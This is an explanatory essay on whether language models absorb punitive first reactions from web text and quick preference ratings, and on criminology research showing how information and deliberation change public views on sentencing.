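# Learning AI values from online opinion or from informed, deliberative judgment

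## What separates a first reaction from an informed judgment, and how does a model learn either?

People answer questions about criminal punishment differently depending on how much they know. Warner, Davis and colleagues note in *Public judgement on sentencing* that for four decades, pollsters around the world found that 70 to 80 percent of respondents thought sentences too lenient. Yet when the same researchers asked jurors in the Australian state of Tasmania to choose a sentence for the offender they had just found guilty, 52 percent chose a milder one than the judge did and 44 percent a harsher one. Most jurors still called sentences in general too lenient. Something similar holds in London, where unpaid lay magistrates sentence offenders part-time alongside legally trained colleagues. *Revising Images of Public Punitiveness*, a comparison of the two groups that Cambridge University Press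 put online in 2018, found no sign among the lay magistrates of the preference for severity seen in polls. Lay magistrates volunteer for the work and gain experience of court, so they differ more from ordinary poll respondents than jurors do.

This gap matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model may learn much of how it judges what is fair or deserved from text that people have posted online and from their ratings of its answers. If most of that material is quick opinion, the model's answers could favor harsher punishment than the same people would after reading the case file. Whether this happens is an empirical question, but calling it a fault would require a moral judgment.

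### Public opinion and public judgment

In his 1991 book *Coming to Public Judgment*, the American pollster Daniel Yankelovich distinguished mass opinion from public judgment. Kirkus Reviews described mass opinion as people's instant reactions. Yankelovich used "public judgment" to mean opinion that people had thought through and whose consequences they accepted. In his account, people reach it in three steps, which Publishers Weekly summarised as learning about a problem, working through the need for change, and forming a coherent and responsible solution.

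*Yankelovich Offers Perspectives On 14 Years Of Practice* (Yankelovich, 2004), a talk looking back on the book, describes "raw opinion" as the view of someone who has given a subject ten minutes. People with such views change them easily, contradict themselves, and have not taken in the consequences of getting what they want. Yankelovich's example was President Clinton's health care plan, for which support averaged 71 percent across 17 polls but fell to 34 percent once interviewers pressed respondents on costs and inconveniences. Readers could not have predicted the drop from the first figure, because it didn't show whether the support was firm or soft.

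Criminologists took up the idea in 2006. *Myths and Misconceptions* (Gelb, 2006), a report for the Sentencing Advisory Council of Victoria, Australia, applied it to sentencing. A follow-up paper, *Measuring Public Opinion about Sentencing*, treated "public judgment" as another name for informed public opinion. In Britain, Green (2006) argued in *Public Opinion Versus Public Judgment About Crime* that lawmakers who invoke the public's wishes on crime cannot know those wishes until people have had a chance to hear the evidence, sort out their mixed feelings and take responsibility for what they recommend. Green wanted the government to run regular deliberative polls, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. In these polls, researchers survey a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced briefings and discuss the issue in groups. Green suggested holding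 a poll after any high-profile crime that alarms the public, when politicians are most tempted to act on first reactions.

These writers disagree about how much information contributes. Yankelovich thought its role was grossly overstated. He accepted that people absorb some facts as they form a judgment, but he thought the process is mostly emotional and social, and that on some issues it takes a society decades. He criticised the deliberative movement for focusing on information and for assuming that people reason their way to a view. Indermaur, writing on sentencing policy in 2012, adopted a middle position from the researchers Price and Neijens, who named three elements of informed opinion: information, deliberation and responsibility-taking. The last two concern how a person approaches the task. On that account, someone who reads a leaflet of crime statistics and then ticks a box has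 completed only part of the process, and we would learn little from a study of leaflets about what a jury-like discussion can do.

The terms need fixing before any evidence can bear on them.

A *first reaction*, also called raw or top-of-the-head opinion, is an answer a person gives at once, with little information and no discussion. Most poll answers are probably first reactions. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell write in *Considered Opinions* that the most fundamental problem of polling is that few respondents to any given question have considered or informed views on it. Indermaur proposed renaming the public opinion poll a "public emotion poll".

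An *informed judgment* is an answer a person gives after learning the relevant facts and weighing considerations on several sides. It need not be mild, as shown by the 44 percent of Tasmanian jurors who favored a harsher sentence than the judge's.

*Deliberation* is structured discussion in which people exchange reasons before giving their answer. A person can also reach an informed judgment alone, so the term does not imply deliberation.

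*Punitiveness* is how severe a punishment a person prefers, or how strongly they say that courts are too lenient. A person can be punitive on one measure but not the other. Many of the Tasmanian jurors chose lenient sentences but said that courts are too lenient. An *information effect* is the change in punitiveness, on either measure, when people receive the details of a case or facts about crime and sentencing.

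### Where values enter a model

A language model is a program that produces text in short chunks, predicting each one from what came before. Its behaviour depends on a vast set of internal numbers. A training procedure, rather than a developer working by hand, adjusts these numbers gradually to bring the output closer to some target. Values can enter the model wherever people supply the target. In its public notice on model training, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, divides the process into two broad steps, pretraining and post-training.

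*Pretraining* splits very large amounts of existing text into tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, and adjusts the model until it predicts each token well from the tokens before it. Nobody specifies at this stage what the model should approve of. But to predict the comments under a news story about a burglary, it has to capture what commenters tend to write about burglars, and to predict a judge's sentencing remarks, it has to capture how judges reason. A pretrained model can continue either kind of document. Which kind it tends to produce depends on the mixture of documents it was trained on and on whether later training favours one voice over another.

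Developers disclose this mixture only in outline. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model's training text came to more than 10 trillion tokens. It included Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that OpenAI's own crawler gathered between about March 2013 and May 2026. OpenAI lists legal and government resources, research repositories, and "community and general-interest sites" among the most relevant sources. The training text also included conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' opt-outs, and synthetic text from OpenAI's earlier models. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, a technical document released with the model, Anthropic reports a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

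Neither company gives proportions. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) reviewed the summaries that developers published under the European Union's AI Act and found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawls. The group contrasts Anthropic's omission with a 2025 lawsuit in which Reddit, a large discussion site, accused the company of scraping its users' comments to train Claude. Outsiders therefore cannot directly work out how much of a model's training data consists of comment threads and how much of court judgments. Developers do adjust this mix to change how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists changes to the composition of its pretraining data among the improvements that made the model better aligned, meaning closer to the conduct its makers intend.

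*Post-training* is everything after pretraining, and people intervene in it more deliberately. One method is to train the model to produce text like a set of example answers. Anthropic refers to "carefully prepared examples". OpenAI and its vendors worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real office work, and OpenAI used other models to generate more examples, including some for safety. A professional who spends an afternoon on an example is giving more than a first reaction. Model-generated examples are harder to classify because they may carry over whatever the generating model had already learned.

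People also steer the model by comparing its answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version in detail. A rater sees a prompt with two candidate answers and picks the better one. That choice is a *preference rating*. Developers collect many of these ratings and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers. A wider gap between two scores means a higher predicted chance that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The reward model then scores new answers from the main model, and training shifts the main model towards answers that score well. A penalty limits how far the main model moves from its starting point. If developers set that penalty low, a slight lean in the scores can produce a much stronger one in the model's behaviour.

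Suppose raters disagree about two answers to a question about a teenage burglar, one recommending prison and the other supervision. The reward model still gives each answer a single score. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the usual method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth, and many developers simplify further by keeping only the majority's choice. A rater who has read a pre-sentence report counts the same as one who has only glanced at the screen. Yankelovich's complaint about polls applies well to this data, because a click doesn't show how much thought went into it. Anthropic says that its reviewers judge answers for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, but its notice doesn't include how long they take or what they read beforehand.

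Finally, developers write principles down and train the model to follow them. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and its method Constitutional AI. In an earlier version of its training notice, Anthropic said that the principles came partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and that they guide training and are used to judge the model's outputs. Anthropic says in another document that Claude learns to apply the principles through its own reasoning, while human trainers continue to review its responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the *Model Spec*, a public statement of intended behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to follow it, but acknowledges in the document that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it.

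Of these inputs, written principles have the best claim to reflect considered judgment, because drafters can revise the wording until they are satisfied, but that judgment is still the drafters' own. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution also combines people's preferences about principles, and that someone must use discretion when two principles conflict. A rule to be fair to both offenders and victims doesn't specify how long a burglar's prison sentence should be, so the model has to decide using something else it has learned.

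### The argument in four premises

Put together, the research on punishment and the methods of training suggest an argument about how developers should choose their data:

1. First reactions are more punitive than informed judgments.
2. Internet text and quick ratings record first reactions.
3. Models absorb what those data record.
4. Informed judgments are the better target for training.

If all four premises are true, a developer who relies on web text and quick ratings will tend to produce a model that is harsher than the public would be on reflection. The developer would then have reason to collect informed judgments and train on those instead. But any one of the premises could be false even if the other three are true.

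Polls and juries might give different results mostly because they are asked different questions, rather than because jurors know more. A poll respondent who hears the word "offenders" can picture the worst of them, whereas a juror sentences a particular person. The Tasmanian jurors answered both kinds of question in one sitting, and they were severe on the general one and fairly mild on the specific one. That result fits this explanation at least as well as the idea that learning the facts makes people more lenient. If informed people turn out to be as punitive as everyone else, training a model on their judgments instead will do little to change its severity, though it might still make its views more stable and consistent.

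It is also uncertain whether online text and ratings record first reactions. The web holds statutes, appeal judgments and criminology as well as angry comments, some commenters know a great deal, and a rater may think hard before choosing. Even data full of first reactions need not produce a punitive model, because later training on example answers and written principles may override what the model learned from the web. It may also do so only partly, so that the earlier learning still affects answers to questions the developers did not anticipate. Only tests of actual models can show which of these happens.

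Experiments can show what people judge once they are informed, but no experiment can establish that those judgments are the better target. Someone who thinks punishment should express a community's anger could accept all the claims about polls, data and models and still see nothing wrong with a model that favors harsh punishment. Indermaur rejects that view because it would make sentencing like the household cat that people kick over frustrations from elsewhere. This objection works against anger unrelated to the crime, but it is weaker against someone who is calm and informed and believes that serious crimes deserve long sentences.

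Punishment is a good test case because researchers have spent decades measuring people's views on it before and after they learn more or talk it over, and few other moral questions have a comparable record. Those views can also be compared with a real judge's sentence, since there usually is one for the same case. The drawback is that crime easily provokes fear, anger and disgust, as Indermaur notes, so the gap between first reactions and informed judgments may well be larger here than on less emotional questions.

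## Do people become less punitive when they are better informed?

The clearest test is to give people different information about the same case and compare their reactions. The criminologists Anthony Doob and Julian Roberts did this in Canada in the early 1980s, as part of research for the federal Department of Justice. They randomly assigned people to read either a newspaper's account of a sentencing hearing or a summary of the court transcript. The sentence was 21 months for assault causing bodily harm. Both texts were about 1,700 words long and described the crime and the offender's criminal record. Roberts and Doob report in *Sentencing and Public Opinion* (1989) that 63 percent of the newspaper group thought the sentence too lenient, compared with 19 percent of the group that read the court summary. More than half of the court summary group thought it too harsh.

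Because participants were assigned their texts at random, the texts probably caused the gap. But nobody read only the bare facts, so it is harder to tell whether the newspaper made its readers more punitive, the court summary made its readers less punitive, or both. The texts were equally long, so the amount of reading can't explain the result. The reporter's choice of details from a hearing seems to matter more. In a sample of almost 800 Canadian newspaper stories about sentencing, 70 percent of the sentences were prison terms, although fines were the most common sentence in court. Only 23 stories stated the maximum penalty for the offence. When researchers asked Canadians where they learned about sentencing, 95 percent named the news media, so most poll respondents have in effect relied for years on accounts like the one the newspaper group read.

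*Bridging the gap between judges and the public* (2007), by the Dutch researchers de Keijser, van Koppen and Elffers, added judges to the comparison. The researchers surveyed 2,127 people, then ran sentencing experiments with 180 criminal court judges and 917 members of the public, using the same case materials for both. As predicted, people who read only a short newspaper report chose much harsher sentences than judges. Reading the full case file made people milder, but they still wanted much more severe sentences than judges did on the same evidence, contrary to the prediction that the two groups would choose the same sentences.

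Elsewhere, people given case details have been as severe as judges or milder. *Public judgement on sentencing*, the paper on the Tasmanian jurors, cites two earlier comparisons that found this, by Diamond and Stalans in 1989 and Lovegrove in 2007. The Dutch finding need not contradict them, because how the public compares with judges depends on how severe the judges are, and that varies between countries and between the cases a researcher picks. A public can become milder with information and still be harsher than its judges, as the Dutch public was.

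Lovegrove's method came closest to giving ordinary people the judge's task. Judges in Victoria, Australia, presented four of their real cases, involving six offenders, to more than 470 people in 32 groups. Each person chose sentences alone before the group discussed what the judge had done. Lovegrove (2011), in *Putting the Offender Back into Sentencing*, reports that participants found many reasons for mitigation, based on the offenders' culpability, their prospects of rehabilitation, and mercy. Lovegrove suspected that people show more humanity when they feel they are dealing with a real person and that their answer matters. The setting could also produce a *demand effect*, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. For example, some may have hesitated to propose a long sentence with a judge in the room explaining the case.

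### What jurors chose in Tasmania and Victoria

Jurors have sat through a whole trial and know the case about as well as the judge does. Between September 2007 and October 2009, Tasmanian judges invited every jury that returned a guilty verdict to stay and listen to the lawyers' submissions on sentence. Jurors who took part chose a sentence before the judge announced one, using a list of options designed to keep them from thinking only of prison. The first questionnaire was returned by 698 jurors from 138 trials, a response rate of 36 percent. Those who agreed to continue then received the judge's sentencing remarks, a booklet of facts about crime and sentencing, and a second questionnaire, which 445 returned. The researchers also interviewed 50 jurors.

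In Tasmania, 52 percent of jurors were milder than the judge and 44 percent were harsher, roughly the even split we would expect if jurors agreed with judges on average and varied around them. These informed jurors were therefore about as severe as their judges, but we can't tell whether the trial had made them milder, because nobody asked them beforehand what sentence they would give for such a crime. In property cases, jurors were more than twice as likely to be milder than the judge as harsher, while in sex, violence and drug cases the split was close to equal.

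Once they knew the real sentence and had read the judge's reasons, 90 percent of jurors called it appropriate, about half of them "very" appropriate and half "fairly" appropriate. Even so, 37.5 percent would have preferred a more severe sentence. Of the jurors who had chosen a harsher sentence than the judge in the first questionnaire, 57 percent still wanted a harsher one in the second, after reading the judge's remarks. Of those who had chosen a milder sentence, only 18 percent still wanted a milder one, so most of the lenient jurors came to accept more punishment than they had first chosen. The judge's reasons may have persuaded them, or they may have deferred to the judge, but in either case the new information often made people more severe.

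Nearly two-thirds of the jurors the researchers approached did not take part, and this self-selection could bias the results in either direction. Angry jurors might have been more willing than others to fill in a form about sentencing, or less willing because they wanted to go home. In Hobart, the state capital, 59 percent responded, compared with 14 percent in the smaller city of Burnie, where the researchers thought jurors might not want neighbours to link them with a sentence. Those who replied were better educated and better paid than the general population. The invitation also came from the trial judge, which may have led jurors to rate the judge more favourably. At first 70 percent of these jurors thought judges were in touch with public opinion, and 83 percent did by the second questionnaire. In earlier surveys of the general public, 18 to 20 percent thought so.

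The same team later surveyed almost a thousand jurors in the neighbouring state of Victoria. According to the University of Tasmania's *The Jury Projects*, 62 percent of them proposed a milder sentence than the judge. That is further from an even split than in Tasmania, and harder to explain as random variation around the judge's sentence. The Victoria Law Foundation's *Watch the 2018 Law Oration* (2018) reports that only 25 percent thought judges were out of touch.

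### Why a general question gets a harsher answer

The second Tasmanian questionnaire asked jurors about sentences in general and about the sentence in their own case. The table shows the percentage of jurors who wanted more severity on each question, and includes their earlier answers to the general question for comparison. The figures come from *Public judgement on sentencing*.

| Type of offence | Sentences in general too lenient, before judge's remarks and booklet | Sentences in general too lenient, afterwards | Wanted a harsher sentence in own case, afterwards |
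|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 78 | 70 | 46 |
| Violence | 73 | 66 | 35 |
| Property | 54 | 46 | 28 |
| Drugs | 54 | 49 | 46 |

For violence, the general question drew almost twice as many demands for severity as the particular case did. The usual explanation is that people imagine the worst offenders when asked a general question. They remember offenders mostly from the news, which favours violent crimes, and an ordinary sentence seems too light for those offenders. Roberts and Doob had direct evidence of whom people picture from a 1983 poll, in which Canadians who had just given their views on sentencing were asked which offenders they had in mind. Violent criminals came to mind for 38 percent and minor property offenders for 3 percent, while fewer than a third had been thinking of offenders in general. About 5 percent of crimes reported to the police were violent.

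People also underestimate how severely courts sentence offenders. In Canada, almost three-quarters of respondents thought that fewer than 60 percent of convicted robbers went to prison, when the actual figure was about 90 percent. In Tasmania, 71 percent of jurors underestimated how often convicted rapists go to prison, and 80 percent did so for burglars. Someone who makes this mistake can call the courts too lenient while wanting the same sentences that the courts already impose. Correcting the mistake will lead that person to complain less about the courts, but not to want less punishment.

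Some of the gap disappears when people are asked a more precise question, even without new information such as case files. The Canadian Sentencing Commission's surveys reminded people that fines, probation and community service were available, then asked what percentage of those convicted of a given crime should go to prison. Averaged over ten offences, the public wanted to imprison 66 percent, and the courts had imprisoned 67 percent. Weighted by the number of offenders, the public's rates would have sent 81,863 people to prison over the period, compared with the 92,415 the courts sent.

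The averages hide large disagreements over particular offences. The public wanted prison for 71 percent of those who assaulted a police officer, while the courts imprisoned 46 percent. For robbery, the public wanted prison for 64 percent and the courts imprisoned 92 percent. Roberts and Doob also left out four offences because the court figures for some of them probably overstated the courts' severity. With all fourteen included, the public was slightly harsher than the courts, at 64 percent against 60, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even so, the result is very different from the 1987 poll, in which 78 percent of Canadians said sentences were not severe enough.

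People also give milder answers to other general questions. When asked to choose, 70 percent of Canadians preferred developing alternatives to prison over building more prisons. Warner, Spiranovic and colleagues found in *Mandatory sentencing* (2018) that jurors in Victoria who thought sentences were too lenient still gave only weak support to mandatory sentences and strong support to judges' discretion. The familiar poll question about leniency may be a poor guide even to people's general views on sentencing.

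If people thought sentences were too lenient only because they imagined a worse offender, then seeing a real one in court for a week should change their minds, at least about that type of crime. This happened in Tasmania for property offences. Among jurors from property trials, 36 percent still called sentences for property crime too lenient, close to the 30 percent who had wanted a harsher sentence than the judge gave in their own case. The gap was wider among jurors from violence trials, at 62 percent against 49, and it also remained in sex cases. Perhaps these jurors decided that their own offender was an exception and still pictured someone worse when they heard "sex offender". The explanation doesn't fit drug cases. Jurors wanted more severity in the case they knew almost as often as they did in general, which looks like a real disagreement with the courts.

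### General facts, costs and reasons

Trials and case files take hours to absorb. General facts about crime and sentencing can be given to everyone in the same leaflet, but they have usually had smaller effects. The Home Office's *Improving public attitudes to the Criminal Justice System* (2002) tested a booklet, a seminar and a video, and all three made people's attitudes somewhat less punitive. However, the researchers cautioned that taking part in such an exercise seemed to improve attitudes by itself, whatever people learned from it.

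In Tasmania, the share of jurors who called sentences too lenient fell by five to eight percentage points after they received the booklet. Every juror in the second stage also received the judge's remarks with it, so the study can't show which of the two made the difference. Only 62 percent read the booklet in full. Afterwards, 38 percent of jurors still believed that recorded crime had gone up, when it had been falling for years, and 49 percent still underestimated how often convicted rapists go to prison. More punitive jurors held more of these false beliefs, but the beliefs may not be what made them punitive. The study's full report, *Jury Sentencing Survey* (Warner, Davis and colleagues, 2010), describes the least punitive jurors as both the best informed and the least fearful. Fear could make people punitive and also lead them to overestimate crime.

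The Sentencing Council, which writes the guidelines that judges follow in England and Wales, recently commissioned a survey there that compared the two kinds of information more directly. Detailed case studies tended to make respondents more lenient, while extra information about the guidelines did little to raise confidence in the system. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies discusses the survey in *How much punishment?*

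General facts can make people much less punitive when they undercut the reason for a punishment. Rose, Kuiper and colleagues (2024), in *Can criminology sway the public*, asked 330 Americans to imagine themselves as policymakers facing a wave of burglary, armed robbery or homicide. They could not afford more police, but they could double prison sentences. Half first read a short research summary, which explained that there is no conclusive evidence that longer sentences deter crime and that the certainty of punishment matters more. Those who read it were much less willing to double sentences. The summary accounted for about a fifth of the variation in answers, which is a big effect for a short text, and the effect was about as large for homicide as for burglary.

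The wording of the question probably contributed to the result. Participants rated statements that began "To effectively prevent" the crime in question, so someone who had just read that longer sentences don't prevent crime had an obvious reason to disagree. They could disagree and still think that murderers deserve twice as long. More than half of the sample described themselves as liberal or very liberal. The experiment is good evidence that people will stop supporting a policy once they believe it doesn't work, but weaker evidence that they want offenders to suffer less.

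Few people seem to consider the cost of prison when they choose a sentence. In *Slippery scales*, Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues (2020) gave 234 American adults a description of a 17-year-old convicted of selling 50 grams of methamphetamine and asked them to choose a sentence of up to six years in juvenile detention. About half of them learned that each year would cost taxpayers $148,000, which could otherwise pay for services known to reduce reoffending. They chose 1.96 years on average, compared with 2.75 for the others, so the cost information shortened sentences by about 29 percent. Some participants also read that each year of detention would prevent three violent crimes, but this made no detectable difference to the sentences they chose.

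In a second experiment, with 301 people, the researchers supplied no facts about prison. They asked one group to list three negative consequences of locking up the young man, a second group to list three positive ones, and a third to list three words with "k" as the third letter. The first group chose 1.74 years, and the other two chose 2.18 and 2.16. Since the first group chose sentences about 20 percent shorter after thinking about things they already knew, at least part of what researchers call an information effect may come from directing people's attention. This fits earlier experiments by members of the same team, in which participants who heard that a prison term would cost taxpayers nothing chose sentences like those of people who had heard nothing about cost. That suggests people don't consider the cost unless someone mentions it.

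A demand effect probably doesn't explain this result, because asking for three benefits of prison was as strong a hint as asking for three drawbacks, yet it had no effect, perhaps because people already had the benefits in mind. The differences in the second experiment were barely statistically significant. In the first, the researchers dropped 11 people who misremembered whether they had read about costs, which can upset the balance between randomly assigned groups.

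Rose's summary and the negative list each gave people reasons on only one side, so the resulting judgments were not fully informed. In their first experiment, Aharoni and colleagues presented both costs and benefits, and the benefits did not cancel the effect of the costs. This result is better evidence about informed judgment than the effect of either prompt alone.

Courts can also explain their sentences. In four survey experiments with 1,778 Dutch participants, Grimmelikhuijsen and van den Bos (2021) tested how little explanation is enough to change people's views, and which kinds matter most. Participants read about the sentence for a serious traffic offence that had ended in death. In the first experiment, a driver whose crash killed two people had received a six-month suspended prison sentence and 240 hours of community service. The control group's text was padded with directions to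 the courthouse so that any effect would come from the explanation's content, not its length. Most studies in this field have weaker controls. Rose and colleagues count the experiments among those in which information about sentencing guidelines made people less punitive. In Tasmania, where jurors had already chosen their own sentences, the judge's reasons mostly helped lenient jurors accept a heavier penalty. An explanation may bring people closer to the court's view whether they start out more lenient or more punitive.

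### The Marshall hypothesis

In 1972, US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would reject it if they knew more. This is the best-known claim about information and punishment. Researchers call it the Marshall hypothesis and have tested it by giving people accurate information about how the penalty works and whether it deters murder.

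Rose and colleagues review studies of whether information changes support for the death penalty, and the results are mixed. In 1976 Sarat and Vidmar gave 200 adults in Massachusetts scientific evidence on deterrence, and support fell, especially among people who already opposed the death penalty or supported it only moderately. Lambert and colleagues found much the same among 700 college students in 2011. But in a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues, evidence on deterrence made supporters more supportive and opponents more opposed. Watamura and colleagues found in 2023 that such evidence had no effect on support in Japan.

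Evidence about deterrence can only change the minds of people whose support for the death penalty depends on deterrence. Someone who wants murderers executed because they deserve it still has that reason after learning that executions save no lives. Rose and colleagues also list studies of wrongful convictions among those that reduced punitiveness. These studies raise a different objection, because even someone who firmly believes that murderers deserve execution has a reason to worry about executing an innocent person. Marshall's prediction may therefore hold for some facts and some supporters but not others.

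### Cases in which information changed little

The clearest case of information failing to make people less punitive comes from an experiment on Irish television. In 2007 a current affairs programme on RTÉ, the national broadcaster, brought 104 members of the public into a studio for a day to examine whether judges were out of touch. *Information and punitiveness*, co-written by the academic who advised the producers, describes what happened. A presenter read out a short account of a real rape, much like a newspaper report, and the audience chose sentences. Actors then re-enacted the hearing from transcripts. The audience heard the police evidence and the victim's statement about what the attack had done to her. They also heard that the defendant had been of good character, felt great remorse, had suffered sexual abuse as a child, and was in treatment for depression and alcohol addiction.

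Then they chose again, and the median sentence was still ten years. The share who wanted life imprisonment fell by five percentage points, which could easily be chance in a group that size. When the audience learned the real sentence, six years with the last 18 months suspended, 82 percent called it too lenient. The share who thought judges did a poor or very poor job rose from 28 to 54 percent.

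The experiment has serious weaknesses, which its authors acknowledge. It had no control group. The audience had volunteered to spend a day on crime and was more worried about it than the country as a whole. Ninety-nine percent were concerned about crime, against 85 percent in a national poll, and 90 percent thought it was rising, against 69 percent. Another rape sentence had caused an uproar just before the recording. The authors thought the actor playing the defendant seemed rather unlikeable and the one playing the judge lacked authority. People may also have answered as they thought the producers wanted, and a programme about whether judges are out of touch could easily have encouraged severity.

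The Tasmanian study also relied on volunteers and had no control group. Anyone who dismisses the Irish result for those reasons should also be cautious about the Tasmanian one, which is much closer to what reformers hope for.

The authors tentatively favour an explanation based on the imagined villain. Details make people milder when the real offender is less frightening than the one they had pictured. A violent attack by a stranger on a young woman walking home is already close to what people picture when they hear the word "rape", so there was little for the details to correct, and some of them made the crime seem worse. The victim's statement may have offset everything the defence put forward. This explanation would also fit the property cases in Tasmania, where the typical burglar is presumably less frightening than the one people imagine.

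Seriousness alone can't explain this, because the same paper notes that many other studies have found milder attitudes after people were given information about very serious cases. The summary of deterrence research made people less punitive about homicide too, although Rose and colleagues asked about a policy and didn't present a victim. The effect seems to depend on whether the new facts make the particular crime look better or worse than people had assumed.

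The limit is clearest for sex offences against children. According to the University of Tasmania, half of the jurors in sex trials in Victoria proposed a milder sentence than the judge, but only 36 percent did when the offence was a sexual assault on a child under 12. These jurors had heard all the evidence, and there is no obvious information they lacked that a leaflet could provide.

People may also know a fact and not accept that it calls for leniency. The Victoria Law Foundation notes that in the Victorian study, 83 percent of judges but only 19 percent of jurors treated an offender's mental disorder or intellectual disability as a reason for a lighter sentence. Lovegrove's groups, in the same state, were more willing to find mitigation when a judge presented the offender to them. The jurors may have seen a disordered offender as more dangerous, or may not have thought the disorder made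 the offender less to blame. The judges and jurors both had the facts but disagreed morally about what followed from them, and more information may never settle that disagreement.

Even when people become less punitive on average, the most punitive tend to change least. In Tasmania, the harsher jurors were the ones who kept their view after reading the judge's remarks, and Sarat and Vidmar's evidence had the most effect on people who did not already strongly support the death penalty. In the first experiment on the cost of detention, liberals who read about the cost cut their average sentence from 2.65 years to 1.50, while conservatives did not change significantly. The difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, and it did not appear in the second experiment.

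Outside a study, the people whose views could change most may never see the information. De Keijser says in Leiden University's *The public's view of punishment* that people are hard to inform and often don't want to be, and that when they are informed, the effect fades within months. Dutch attempts to explain sentencing to the general public have attracted little interest.

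## Do people become less punitive when they deliberate together?

A deliberative poll avoids part of this problem. Its organisers pick people at random and give them reasons to attend, so they also reach some who would never open a booklet about sentencing. The first such poll, held in Manchester in April 1994, was about crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell designed it and describe it in *Considered Opinions*.

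### How the Manchester poll ran

Interviewers visited a random sample of British voters at home, and 869 of them (74 percent) filled in a questionnaire on crime policy. The interviewers then invited them to a weekend in Manchester a few weeks later, offering a good hotel, £50, a chance to appear on television and the opportunity to question politicians. Of these, 301 came. They closely resembled those who stayed at home, including in their views on punishment, although they knew a little more about law and politics.

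Participants received a booklet that set out the main proposals for dealing with crime and the arguments for and against them. The Independent, a newspaper that co-sponsored the poll, drafted the booklet and provided the moderators. The designers count the weeks before the discussion as part of the treatment, because people who expect to discuss crime on television start following the news and talking to their families about it.

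On Friday evening the participants watched a short documentary about the issues. They spent most of the weekend in 20 small groups, which the organisers had filled at random so that people would meet a wider range of views than usual. On Saturday the groups talked for three and a half hours, questioned panels of experts for three hours, and talked for another hour. On Sunday they questioned members of parliament from the three main parties for two hours and talked in their groups for another hour. Then everyone filled in the same questionnaire again.

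### Which answers moved

Sixteen of the questions dealt with punishment. The average answers to 12 of them became less punitive by a statistically significant amount, and the other four did not change significantly. The table shows six of those 12, followed by three of the other four. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the strongest support.

| Proposal | Before | After |
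|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 |
| Give stiffer sentences generally | 4.18 | 3.79 |
| Send only dangerous criminals to prison | 3.07 | 3.44 |
| Send fewer people to prison | 2.79 | 3.14 |
| Give every murderer a life sentence | 4.33 | 3.99 |
| Give more offenders community service | 3.76 | 3.99 |
| Make prison life tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| Make life sentences mean life | 4.48 | 4.45 |
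| Use the death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 |

The average changes were a third to half a point. The designers thought a full point would be almost unattainable, because many people start near the middle of the scale and some move in the opposite direction. According to The Independent's *New-style poll reveals people's real opinions*, the share of participants who thought prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57 to 38 percent. On average, participants still wanted stiffer sentences afterwards, but less strongly than before.

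The designers had the impression that people had learned how expensive prison is and how little it may achieve. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 percent. Facts like these are much more relevant to how many people a country should imprison than to what a murderer deserves, which may be why opinion on the death penalty did not change.

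Participants were probably not just trying to please the liberal academics who organised the event, though they may have guessed that the organisers hoped for milder answers. Support for reducing unemployment and poverty as a way to cut crime fell from 3.10 to 2.35 on a four-point scale, one of the largest shifts of the weekend, and support for firmer discipline in schools rose.

The average can stay stable even when many people change their answers. On the death penalty, 42 percent of participants gave a different answer the second time, but the changes cancelled out. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) call this reshuffling "opinion mixing" and measure it by how closely participants' rank orders before and after deliberation match. However, some of the reshuffling in Manchester would have happened without deliberation. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology describes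 a study in which the same people chose punishments for the same crimes twice, a year apart. Few stuck to their first choice, and those who chose prison both times often changed the sentence length by months or years, but the averages hardly changed.

This makes the Manchester averages more convincing. The poll had no control group, so news during those weeks could have changed everyone's views. But average views on punishment don't usually change much even in a year, and the poll's designers could think of no media coverage that would explain the shift.

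It is harder to say why the weekend changed people's minds. The designers combined the punishment questions into one score from 0 to 1, which fell from 0.597 to 0.537. Participants who answered all seven factual questions correctly at the end moved about 0.075 further towards leniency than those who got none right. Being in the most punitive group instead of the most lenient one shifted a participant by up to about 0.07 towards severity. The designers conclude that learning mattered somewhat more than group influence. That was true on average across the five topics they analysed, but on punishment the two effects were about equal. Together with people's starting views, they explained only 8 percent of the variation in how far people moved on punishment. Final knowledge is also an imperfect measure of learning, because someone who knew all the answers before arriving gets the same score as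 someone who learned them there.

### How long the change lasts

Hough and Park (2002), in *How Malleable Are Attitudes to Crime and Punishment?*, analysed 297 of the Manchester participants and also found them less punitive on many but not all measures. Interviewers questioned participants again roughly ten months after the weekend. *Information and punitiveness*, the paper on the Irish television experiment, cites Hough and Park's follow-up as evidence that the softer attitudes lasted many months.

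A stricter test in Australia had a less encouraging result. Indermaur, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *A matter of judgement*, randomly assigned people either to receive information and deliberate about it or to a control group. General punitiveness, confidence in the courts and acceptance of alternatives to prison all changed significantly straight after the session. Nine months later the changes had gone, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

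The Australian study deserves more weight on durability because it had a randomly assigned control group at the follow-up and the Manchester poll had none. Both results may be right, though. The Manchester participants had weeks of anticipation, a weekend of discussion and a national television programme about what they had done, which is hard to forget. Results on other subjects also vary. *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* followed people who had spent six days deliberating about energy and climate. Their opinions changed in two of five policy areas, and those changes were still there six months later.

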